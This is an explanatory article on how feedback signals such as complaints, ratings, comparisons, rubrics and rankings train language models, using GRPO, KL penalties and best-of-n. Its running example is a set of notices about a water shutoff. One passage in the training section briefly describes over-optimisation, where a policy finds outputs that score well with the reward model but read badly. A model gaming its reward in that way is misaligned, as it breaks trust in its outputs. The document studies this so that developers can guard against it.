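# Feedback signals that distinguish excellent from merely acceptable generated outputs

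## What feedback on generated outputs is and how models learn from it

A generative model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can produce many answers of varying quality to the same request. Feedback is what a person or program reports about an answer after the model generates it. Developers use feedback to choose between answers, to compare models and, above all, to train the next model. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, treats feedback as a function that takes a request and one or more outputs and can return a single bit (good or bad), a number, an ordering or a paragraph of prose. How much a model can learn about excellence depends heavily on the form of the feedback.

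### One request, four answers

Suppose the manager of a block of flats asks a model to write a notice telling residents that the water will be off on Thursday from 9 to 12 while plumbers replace a pipe. The model writes four versions.

- Answer A is one clear sentence with the wrong day in it, Wednesday.
- Answer B has the right day and hours, but in the fourth line, below an apology and a history of the pipe.
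- Answer C is one correct sentence and nothing more.
- Answer D opens with the correct day and hours, advises residents to fill a jug beforehand and to run the cold tap afterwards until the water clears, and gives a phone number for anyone who needs water for medical reasons.

A is wrong, B and C are acceptable, and D is excellent. The manager might record the following about them under seven forms of feedback. The numbers are made up and chosen to keep later arithmetic easy.

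| Form of feedback | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | "Wrong day" | none | none | none |
| Rating, 1 to 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Comparison with B | worse | – | slightly better | much better |
| Ranking | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Rubric, out of 10 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Written critique | "It's Thursday" | "Put the time first" | "Tell people to store water" | "Ready to post" |
| Calls to the office | 41 | 12 | 9 | 2 |

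A manager who replies only when something is wrong will reply once, about A. This is failure-only feedback, and it doesn't distinguish the best notice from the clumsiest usable one.

The ratings do separate D from B and C, but only because this manager is sparing with 5s. A more generous manager would give 1, 5, 5 and 5, and the developer would learn no more than from the complaint. This bunching at the top is called score saturation, and it also affects automated judges, which are language models that developers prompt to score or compare outputs. In *Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026), such a judge scored summaries by five models on three public collections of long documents. Every model averaged at least 9.97 out of 10 for avoiding invented content. Those scores may well have been accurate, but a buyer could not use them to choose between the models. On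 a separate set of contracts, eight models scored almost identically for avoiding invented content, but the share of key details they kept ranged from 14% to 46%.

A manager who compares two notices doesn't have to decide what earns a 5. The manager only has to prefer D to B, and can add how strong the preference is ("much better"). But a comparison doesn't show whether either notice is fit to post, since one of two useless notices can still win. A ranking combines several comparisons, so ranking four answers gives six. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that OpenAI had people rank between four and nine answers per request when it trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

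A rubric is a list of explicit criteria. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) reports that each rubric item in HealthBench, a medical benchmark, has a criterion, a positive or negative point value and a mark for whether the answer met it. The manager's rubric gives 5 points for the correct day and hours, 2 for putting them in the first line, 2 for practical advice and 1 for a phone number. If the manager had listed only the first criterion, B, C and D would all have scored 5, so a rubric can separate strong answers from weaker ones only if its writer knew what makes an answer strong.

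A developer could learn how to turn C into D only from the critique row. Fernandes and colleagues argue more generally that neither numbers nor rankings capture detailed information about what is wrong with an output. The calls to the office are a measured result, and the closest of the seven to what the manager cares about. But to get them, the manager has to post each notice in a similar building and wait until Thursday, and the difference between 12 calls and 9 could still be luck.

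### Latent quality and the acceptability threshold

A developer wants to know how good each notice is. This unobserved degree of goodness is called latent quality, and every signal, including those in these rows, measures it imperfectly. On a scale from 0 to 100, A might have a latent quality of 20, B 60, C 65 and D 90. The acceptability threshold is the level of quality below which a judge objects. If the threshold is 50, the judge objects only to A.

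A signal can then show whether an output is good enough or which of several good outputs is better. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) combines both judgments in one model of a vote. Its data come from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a public website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". In the model, a voter perceives qualities $q_1$ and $q_2$ and has a threshold $t$. If $\max(q_1, q_2) < t$, the voter rejects both answers; otherwise the voter prefers the one with the higher quality. Given B and C, a voter with a threshold of 50 prefers C, but at a threshold of 70 the same voter chooses "both are bad", even though the difference in quality between B and C hasn't changed.

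Thresholds do seem to move like this. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it rose even when the same voter judged the same pair again. In 2024, when voters cast 92% of these votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. People became harder to satisfy, but their sense of which model was better stayed the same.

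A win rate is the share of comparisons, over many requests, in which one model's output beats another's. It can rise even if users are no less likely to find both outputs bad. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical Arena model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against one from May 2023, yet the share of all votes on the site that were "both are bad" rose from 19.4% to 20.6%.

Some feedback forms mix the two questions. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a comparison with four buttons: left preferred, right preferred, both good and both bad. A voter who sees B and D can truthfully press "both good", but then the developer doesn't learn that D was better.

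The opposite mistake is to treat every gap in scores as a preference. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) assumes that the answers to a request fall into classes of equally good answers, because people can't perceive very small differences. A scorer then needs to separate answers from different classes and treat answers within a class as ties. For most residents, B and C, which scored 60 and 65, probably belong in the same class. A developer who always rewarded C above B would be training the model on a distinction that few readers notice.

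### From feedback to training

Training involves far more outputs than people could read, so developers usually train a reward model to stand in for the human judge. This model, typically a language model with a modified last layer, takes a request and an output and returns one number. Developers feed it pairs of outputs and adjust it until the output that people preferred gets the higher number. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that people prefer one output to the other. This process often discards the strength of a preference. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to reduce both "much better" and "slightly better" to "better". Meta kept this information for Llama 2 by requiring a wider score gap for a stronger preference, but dropped the requirement for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. An automated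 judge that needs only a well-written prompt can replace the reward model, and a program can assign the reward when a request has a checkable answer.

The model in training is the policy: a probability distribution over the outputs it might write for each request. In reinforcement learning the policy writes some outputs, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy so that outputs with good scores become more likely and outputs with bad scores less likely. The optimiser needs a standard for "good", and most methods use some version of the average. An output's advantage is how far it beats that average. Group-relative training, of which GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is the common form, takes the average from other outputs to the same request:

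$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$ in a group of $n$. Take the ratings 1, 4, 4 and 5 as rewards. Their mean is 3.5 and their standard deviation 1.5, so A gets −1.67, B and C get +0.33 each, and D gets +1.00. Training pushes hard against the wrong notice, and it mildly encourages the two mediocre ones.

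Now suppose the model has stopped making mistakes like A, and the group holds only B, C and D. With rewards of 4, 4 and 5, the advantages are −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41, so training now steers the policy away from the acceptable notices. If the manager only complains, and silence counts as a reward of 1, all three notices get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Groups like this are common. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a small language model on questions with an answer key. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, and these groups gave the policy almost no usable signal.

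A reward model is only a proxy for latent quality, and a policy that chases its score too far may find outputs that score well and read badly. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. To hold it off, developers charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

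Here $x$ is the request, $y$ the output, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

Suppose the starting model writes A, B and C 30% of the time each and D 10% of the time, for an average rating of 3.2. A policy that always wrote D would average 5, at a KL divergence of 2.30. A policy that wrote D 40% of the time and the others 20% each would average 3.8, at a divergence of 0.31. If we score each policy by its average rating minus $\beta$ times its divergence, the 40% policy scores higher with $\beta = 1$, at 3.49 to 2.70. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that always writes D scores higher, at 4.77 to 3.77. How far a developer should let the policy move from the starting model depends on how much they can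 trust the reward among the best outputs.

Developers can also use feedback without changing the model. In best-of-n selection, the model writes $n$ outputs and a reward model or judge picks the one to deliver. If D turns up 10% of the time and the selector always recognises it, the selected output will be D 34% of the time with four samples and 81% with sixteen. Real selectors are less reliable. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on varied preferences, the strongest model picked the best of four candidates about 49% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the selected outputs, a method known as rejection sampling, but the selector's mistakes then go into the training data.

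### Most answers now clear the threshold

When models failed often, giving feedback mostly meant finding the failures. That has changed for ordinary requests. In the conference talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (AI Engineer, 2026), Peter Gostev of Arena tracked how often voters rejected both answers when comparing two of the 25 strongest models. The rate was roughly 17 to 20% before reasoning models (models that work through a problem before they answer), about 12% after OpenAI released the first of them, o1, and about 9% in the latest period. For software requests from experts, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

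These rates describe pairs, so the failure rate for single answers is probably higher. If each answer failed independently 30% of the time, both would fail in 9% of pairs. Both models tend to fail on the same hard requests, which would put the single-answer rate below 30%, but some voters will pick the less bad of two bad answers, which would put it higher. Most answers pass under any plausible estimate. Gostev also notes that users now make harder requests and expect more. Both changes should have raised the rejection rate, so its fall, if anything, understates the progress.

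Gostev found that models had improved much less in medicine, finance and law than in mathematics, so failure reports are still very useful in those three fields. When he asked models to build games, the results were recognisably games, but their mechanics were incoherent and dull. He knew of no strong benchmark that would distinguish them from good games. A developer who receives only failure reports learns from a shrinking share of outputs and doesn't find out what would make a working game worth playing.

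### What could settle which signal works

Mathematics can show what information a feedback signal can carry. If two outputs always draw the same feedback, no amount of it will distinguish them, whoever the judge is. Experiments are needed to test whether real judges behave as the mathematics assumes. When the same people rate and compare the same items, researchers can measure how consistent each method is, though the items often differ widely in quality. Studies of experts and readers judging outputs that are already good are more relevant to telling excellent from acceptable. They can show whether informed people agree on what excellent means, but their samples tend to be small.

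Reward models and automated judges are easier to test, because researchers can check thousands of verdicts against human choices or known answers. But according to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a reward that is accurate on a fixed benchmark can still fail in training once the policy starts to write new kinds of answers. To find out whether a better signal produces better outputs, researchers have to train the same model on different signals and compare the outputs, and they need a trustworthy judge for that comparison. Records from deployed systems cover more real requests than any laboratory could collect, but users choose whether to respond, and their standards and requests change from month to month.

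## Why feedback on failures alone says nothing about strong outputs: mathematical argument

The manager who replied only about notice A gave the developer no way to rank B, C and D. Whether more notices and more managers would help depends on how a judge's objections decrease as quality rises. In the simplest case, the judge never objects to an output that meets the acceptability threshold.

### A judge with a fixed threshold

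The judge objects to an output $y$ when its latent quality $q(y)$ is below a threshold $t$, and otherwise stays silent. Suppose $t = 50$ and there are two hypotheses about the notices. Under the first, D has a quality of 90 and B has 60. Under the second, D has 60 and B has 90. To find out which is true, the developer shows both notices to the judge as many times as possible.

Both notices lie above 50 under either hypothesis, so the probability of silence is 1 every time. Any record of feedback then has the same likelihood under both:

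$$\frac{P(\text{feedback} \mid \text{D is better})}{P(\text{feedback} \mid \text{B is better})} = \frac{1 \times 1 \times \cdots \times 1}{1 \times 1 \times \cdots \times 1} = 1$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so the developer's odds never change, however many showings there are. This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because any change to the qualities of the adequate outputs leaves the feedback the same as long as none of them crosses $t$.

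Complaints can still affect outputs that drew none, because a model generalises from the features of those that did. If residents object to notices that put the time below twenty lines of apology, the model may learn to avoid apologies altogether, and B, which has a short one, will become rarer than C. That generalisation happens to be right. But the model could instead learn that shorter is better, and then it would write C more often and D less. The complaints fit both generalisations equally well. Which one the model makes depends on its earlier training, and no later complaint will correct it, because this judge never complains about C or D.

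The proof also requires a fixed threshold. Real thresholds differ between people and, as the Arena votes showed, drift from month to month. One resident will object to any notice without a phone number, while a neighbour is content with C. Across many residents, the complaint rate for a notice is the share of people whose threshold lies above its quality. That share falls as quality rises, so complaint rates can rank adequate outputs, but doing so takes many outputs.

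### Complaints that grow rarer with quality

A common way to model this is a logistic curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta}}, \qquad \theta = \frac{q - t}{s}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a complaint, $t$ is now the typical threshold, and $s$ measures how widely thresholds vary. Statisticians measure how much one observation reveals about $\theta$ by its Fisher information. The more information each output carries, the fewer outputs the developer needs for a given precision. For a yes-or-no signal it equals the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of the signal, and the slope of a logistic curve has size $p(1-p)$, so

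$$I(\theta) = \frac{\left(p(1-p)\right)^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p)$$

If an output draws a complaint with probability p, the information in that feedback can be measured as p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when half of outputs draw complaints, 0.0099 (about a twenty-fifth as much) when 1% do, and about 0.001 when 0.1% do. As outputs improve, silence becomes more predictable, so the developer learns less from it.

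Suppose a developer has two versions of a notice-writing model, with complaint rates of 1% and 0.1%. The second is much better by this measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the usual 5% level, the developer needs

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 1{,}050$$

outputs from each version. Even then the verdict rests on about a dozen messages, ten or eleven about the first version and one about the second.

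Now suppose that people compare the two versions side by side, and that comparisons follow the same logistic scale as complaints. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses a form of the Bradley–Terry formula that applies the logistic function to the gap between two scores. The two versions differ by 2.31 on this scale, so the better one should win 91% of comparisons. Nine comparisons are then enough for about 80% power if the developer declares a winner whenever one version wins at least eight.

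The same difference of 2.31 can sit anywhere on the scale, and the cost of detecting it through complaints changes enormously.

| Complaint rates of the two versions | Outputs needed from each version | Direct comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 9% | 16 | 9 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 1,050 | 9 |
| 0.1% and 0.01% | 10,650 | 9 |

When half of the outputs fail, complaints are nearly as efficient as comparisons. Each further tenfold drop in the failure rate makes complaints about ten times less efficient relative to comparisons. Both methods need more data to detect smaller differences. To tell apart two versions with complaint rates of 1% and 0.8%, the developer would need about 35,000 outputs from each version or about 620 comparisons.

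The calculation assumes that comparisons and complaints share a scale, but people may well be less consistent when they compare than when they complain. Even if comparisons were three times as noisy, the developer in the main example would need about 56 of them, still far fewer than 1,050 outputs. The logistic curve also favors complaint data, because it never reaches zero. If no reader's threshold lies above 85, outputs from 85 to 100 draw no complaints, and the strict proof applies to them again.

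One large advantage of complaints is that they cost the developer almost nothing. A service that answers a million requests a day will produce the required 1,050 outputs within minutes, so for a busy service, failure-only feedback in the noisy case is wasteful but not useless. However, those outputs have to be of the same type. Complaint rates can rank two versions of a model or two styles of notice, but a training algorithm has to score individual answers, and most answers go to one person once. At a complaint rate of 1% or 0.1%, the absence of a complaint from that person gives almost no information about the answer.

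Readers who don't complain also include dissatisfied ones who didn't bother to write in. If a share $\rho$ of dissatisfied readers write in, the developer observes a complaint rate of $\rho p$. A rate of 0.1% might mean that one reader in a thousand was dissatisfied and wrote in, or that one in a hundred was dissatisfied and a tenth of those wrote in. When $\rho$ is 10% for both versions, true rates of 1% and 0.1% become observed rates of 0.1% and 0.01%, and the developer needs 10,650 outputs from each version to tell them apart. The problem is worse if $\rho$ differs between the versions, because a version that goes mainly to people who never write in will seem better than it is. Collecting more data will then make the developer more confident in the wrong estimate.

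### What a policy learns from pass and fail

Training carries the same limit over to the policy. The training objective from the last section, reward minus a KL penalty, has a well-known solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes each output's starting probability and multiplies it by a factor that depends only on its reward. Under failure-only feedback any two adequate outputs get the same reward, so the factors cancel:

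$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) describes this property for pairs of correct answers. If the starting model is three times as likely to write B as D, the trained policy will be too. In the earlier example, the starting model wrote A, B and C 30% of the time each and D 10%. Perfect failure-only feedback removes A and leaves B and C at 43% each and D at 14%. D, the excellent notice, becomes more common only because it receives a proportional share of A's 30%.

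A decomposition in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason from another side. Let $a$ be the share of adequate outputs before training and $z$ the share afterwards. The KL divergence splits into three parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(z \,\|\, a) + z\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{+} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}) + (1-z)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{-} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-})$$

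The first part penalizes changes in how often the policy passes. The second and third penalize rearranging probability among the adequate outputs ($\pi^+$) and among the inadequate ones ($\pi^-$). A pass/fail reward depends only on $z$, so shifting probability from B to D would incur the second penalty without increasing the reward. The best policy therefore leaves the adequate outputs in their old proportions.

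Developers don't always use an explicit KL penalty. Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that the formula is still a reasonable model because developers start from the base policy and rarely train to convergence, so the policy stays fairly close to the base. Without any penalty, every mixture of adequate outputs gets the same reward, so chance and the optimiser's tendencies determine which mixture the policy learns.

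More detailed feedback does not help either, unless the detail concerns quality. Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied a method in which a copy of the model sees one of the model's own correct answers and guides each new answer word by word. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded regions, group-relative training with a KL penalty kept both. The word-by-word method collapsed onto whichever region the starting model slightly preferred, at every penalty strength. It changed the odds between correct answers, but only by favouring those the model already preferred.

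### A ceiling on the win rate

A win rate puts a number on the loss. Rank the starting model's outputs to a request from worst to best and give each a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. An output at percentile $u$ beats a random output of the starting model with probability $u$, so a policy's win rate over the starting model is the average percentile of its outputs. (This treats exact ties as too rare to matter.)

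If 80% of the starting outputs are adequate, perfect failure-only feedback removes the bottom fifth and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. The remaining percentiles are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 and average 0.60, so the win rate against the starting policy rises from 0.50 to 0.60. It can't go higher, however large the penalty for failure. The KL divergence from the starting policy is $\ln(1/0.8) = 0.22$.

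By comparison, a selector that draws two outputs and correctly picks the better one wins 67% of the time, because the larger of two random percentiles averages two thirds. Its KL divergence is $\ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.19$, so it has a higher win rate and a lower divergence than the previous case. Gui and colleagues derive the general formulas for the best of $n$ samples, a win rate of $n/(n+1)$ and a divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that these are, strictly speaking, upper bounds. The bound on the divergence is close when no single output is very likely, as with most long texts.

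Gui and colleagues also derive the highest win rate any policy can reach at a given KL divergence. Comparing this limit with the failure-only ceiling, $1 - a/2$, shows how the difference between them changes as the starting model improves.

| Starting outputs that are adequate | Highest win rate from failure-only feedback | KL divergence | Highest win rate from a full ranking at the same divergence |
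|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.525 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| 99% | 0.505 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

For a model that fails half the time, failure-only feedback delivers about four fifths of the improvement that a perfect ranking could. This falls to about an eighth when 99% of the model's outputs are adequate. Failure-only feedback can't improve the model beyond that point, whereas a developer with a ranking can move the policy further and keep gaining. Beirami and colleagues give the simplest example, a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-$n$ selection can never move this model by more than $\ln 2$, or 0.69, in KL divergence, even with a thousand samples, because once the bad output is gone, only the good one remains.

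These figures for rankings assume a ranker that makes no mistakes, and errors among the best outputs would reduce its advantage. They also assume a fixed acceptability threshold, which a developer could reasonably raise. If judges begin to object to everything below the median of the current model's outputs, the ceiling goes back up to 0.75, and if they keep raising the threshold as the model improves, the gains continue. This works only because the judges are now separating good outputs from better ones, and to know where to put each new threshold, they must already have a rough ranking in mind.

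### Groups in which every answer passes

Group-relative training can make the loss complete. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out exactly what one update does when rewards are pass or fail. If $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group pass, then

$$\text{update} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\left(\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-}\right)$$

The difference in brackets is a direction: towards what makes the passing answers more likely, on average, and away from what makes the failing ones likely. The fraction in front is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and it sets the size of the signal. With eight answers per group it takes these values:

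| Answers that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Size of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 0.48 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

When all eight answers pass, the signal is zero, as it was for B, C and D under complaints alone, even if the answers range from barely usable to superb. In mixed groups, all passing answers have the same advantage. With seven passes, B and D would both get +0.38, so training would steer the policy away from the failure without favoring the excellent notice over the clumsy one.

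These groups that give no signal become more common as a model improves. If each answer passes with probability $P$, all $G$ answers in a group pass or all fail with probability $P^G + (1-P)^G$. For groups of eight, that is 17% at a pass rate of 80%, 66% at 95% and 92% at 99%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with records of how often the language model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one. At a group size of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal. Raising the group size to 64 would cut this to 17%, but at least 11% would give no signal at any size, because the model always or never solved them.

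Some developers avoid the waste by discarding unanimous groups and sampling replacements, as a method called DAPO does. This saves updates but steers training towards requests on which the model still fails. Larger groups have a similar drawback because they're more likely to include a rare failure, which the policy then learns about.

The same algorithm can learn from a group of passing answers if they get different rewards. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, first trained a model with rewards for solving problems and their sub-questions, then continued with a reward that also graded correct solutions by how much of their reasoning was useful. In this second stage, the average solution shrank from 6,948 to 5,815 tokens (word fragments), and the share of useful steps rose from 61% to 65%, with accuracy almost unchanged. The size of the gain is uncertain because the second stage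 also added training, and a language model judged usefulness in both training and evaluation. But with pass/fail rewards, a group in which every solution was correct would have given no signal in that stage.

### Training only on wrong answers

The most serious evidence against this argument comes from mathematics. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models using feedback only on their incorrect answers. The model attempted each of 7,500 competition-style problems eight times, a program checked the final answers, and the optimiser made the wrong attempts less likely. The researchers compared this with training on correct answers only and with two standard methods that use both, GRPO and the older PPO.

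They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the test problems of MATH, the collection it trained on:

| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| GRPO (both) | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| PPO (both) | 76.6% | 96.3% |

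The model trained only on its failures came within a point of the standard methods with one attempt and beat them with 256. On AIME 2025, a much harder competition, training raised its score with one attempt from 6.1% to 10.0%, compared with 10.3% for GRPO. With 256 attempts it reached 53.3%, compared with GRPO's 50.0%. Gains this large would be surprising if feedback on failures carried so little information.

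Zhu and colleagues explain the result by looking at what happens when the model lowers the probability of a wrong word. Language models choose each word by turning a list of scores, one per candidate, into probabilities. Suppose the model picked word $w$, with probability $\pi_w$, in an answer that turned out to be wrong. The update changes the scores in proportion to

$$\Delta z_w = -\pi_w(1 - \pi_w), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\pi_v\,\pi_w \ \text{ for every other word } v$$

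When training penalizes a wrong word, the word loses probability and every alternative gains in proportion to how likely it already was, so most of the gain goes to the words that were already most likely. Once the model makes no more mistakes on a problem, that problem produces no further updates.

The same rule applies to the notices if each is treated as a single choice. If the model writes A, B and C with probability 0.3 each and D with 0.1, and the judge objects to A, the score of A falls by 0.21, those of B and C rise by 0.09 each, and that of D rises by 0.03. After one step, B is 3.19 times as likely as D, up from 3 times. Zhu and colleagues used no KL penalty in this training, so nothing kept the odds from shifting slightly towards the mediocre notice, which the model already preferred.

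Training on wrong answers alone therefore works well if the model's second choice is usually right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve 97% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, so it mainly needed to stop choosing wrong solutions. Qwen3-4B, the second model that Zhu and colleagues trained, provides more direct evidence. Its "thinking" mode scores 94.5% on the same test with one attempt. Training on wrong answers alone, with that mode switched off, brought the model to 94.0%, close to what it could already do.

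*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested this dependence by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, which it could already do well, and on logic puzzles, which it could hardly do at all.

| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | SynLogic (logic puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 1.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 68.7 | 1.5 |
| Correct answers only | 70.3 | 24.8 |
| Both | 71.0 | 42.6 |

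On the puzzles, telling the model only what was wrong achieved nothing, because nearly everything it wrote was wrong and the probability taken from one bad answer went to another. Even a few correct answers gave training something to shift that probability toward. Training on wrong answers alone can still help a weak model, however. Wu and colleagues class Llama-3.1-8B as weak at mathematics, yet this training raised its MATH500 score from 32.5 to 36.9, most of the way to the 38.6 it reached when trained on both correct and wrong answers.

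Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the experiment on three models and got less favorable results. Training on wrong answers alone helped a mathematics model, though less than training on both kinds of answer, and it damaged a model that had already learned to reason from a stronger one. A third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, made no steady progress and ended up producing garbled characters. Tang and colleagues explain that training kept moving probability away from likely words without indicating where it should go, and some of it went to nonsense. Zhu and colleagues had also seen performance decline after hundreds of updates. Their best recipe prevented the decline by including correct answers at a tenth of the weight of wrong ones.

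None of this conflicts with the proof, which concerns the order of outputs above the acceptability threshold. A final answer in mathematics is right or wrong, and a correct solution earns no extra credit on the tests for being elegant or clear. The threshold is therefore also the top of the scale, and a model that stops failing has reached the highest possible score. Zhu and colleagues leave open how their method would do on subjective tasks, where quality comes in degrees.

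Their work does show that failure-only feedback can produce excellent outputs if the model already favours them. Suppose the starting model wrote D 60% of the time, A 30%, and B and C 5% each. Removing A would then bring D to 86%, compared with 14% in the original example. The judge gives the same feedback, "Wrong day", in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the model had learned beforehand.

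Developers sometimes do better to ignore even the passes. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, studied checkers that are reliable when they reject an output but not when they approve one. A program that fails a test certainly has a bug, but one that passes a handful of public tests may still be wrong. On one set of coding problems, 64.5% of the passing programs were wrong. GRPO rewards those programs as if they were correct. Xu and colleagues penalised only the failures, with larger penalties when more of the group had passed. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 52.9% of problems within 16 attempts across five benchmarks, compared with 48.9% after GRPO and 46.9% before training.

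The method's advantage over GRPO depended on having many attempts. On the CodeContests benchmark, it scored 26.9% with a single attempt, against GRPO's 37.2%, but 67.0% with 512 attempts, against GRPO's 48.5%. A user who wants one good program would need a way to find it among the 512, and a checker that can only reject would still leave several candidates. The method also needs the checker to reject answers regularly. With 16 attempts per problem, it fell behind GRPO only with the larger of the two models on a mathematics test, and only slightly. On that test, the checker rejected only about 9% of wrong answers.

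Xu and colleagues describe the limitation in much the same terms as the proof, saying that negative feedback specifies what the policy should avoid but not where the freed probability should go. One extension they suggest is comparing the passing answers with one another.

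## What ratings, comparisons and rankings reveal: statistical theory

Judges can distinguish between acceptable outputs by grading, comparing or ranking them. Each format has a standard statistical model that links judges' reports to latent quality, and most of these models are decades older than language models. Developers can use the statistical models to work out how much they can learn from a given number of judgements, and where each format fails when every output is good.

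### Ratings

When rater $j$ reads output $i$, the usual model assumes that the rater perceives

$$x_{ij} = q_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the latent quality, $b_j$ is the rater's leniency and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random noise with standard deviation $s$. Cut points $t_k$ turn the perception into a score: anything above the highest cut point gets a 5, anything between the top two gets a 4, and so on. If the noise follows a logistic curve with scale $h$, then

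$$P(\text{score} \le k) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{t_k - q_i - b_j}{h}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this "ordered logit" (without the leniency term) as the most common choice. The ordered probit uses normal noise instead.

Suppose the noise is normal with $s = 10$ and a perception above 80 earns a 5. A manager with no leniency gives a 5 to notice D, which has a quality of 90, in 84% of readings, to C in 7% and to B in 2%. A manager who is 30 points more lenient gives a 5 to B in 84% of readings, to C in 93% and to D practically always. If the lenient manager rates the clumsy notice, B, and the strict one rates the excellent notice, D, the two notices get 5s equally often.

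A developer can estimate each manager's leniency if the managers rate some of the same notices, although leniency may change over time. No correction helps with the ceiling. An even better notice, with a quality of 100, would get a 5 from the strict manager in 98% of readings, noticeably more often than D would. The lenient manager would rate D below 5 about once in 30,000 readings, and the better notice even less often. For outputs this good, the lenient manager's 5 works like silence in failure-only feedback, except that the threshold is higher, at the last cut point.

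### Comparisons

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of comparisons in 1927. A judge perceives both outputs with noise and picks the one that seems better. If the two errors are independent and normal, with standard deviation $s$ each, then

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q_i - q_j}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Leniency raises both perceptions equally, so it cancels. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's model of 1952 replaces the normal curve with the logistic one:

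$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{q_i - q_j}{h}\right)$$

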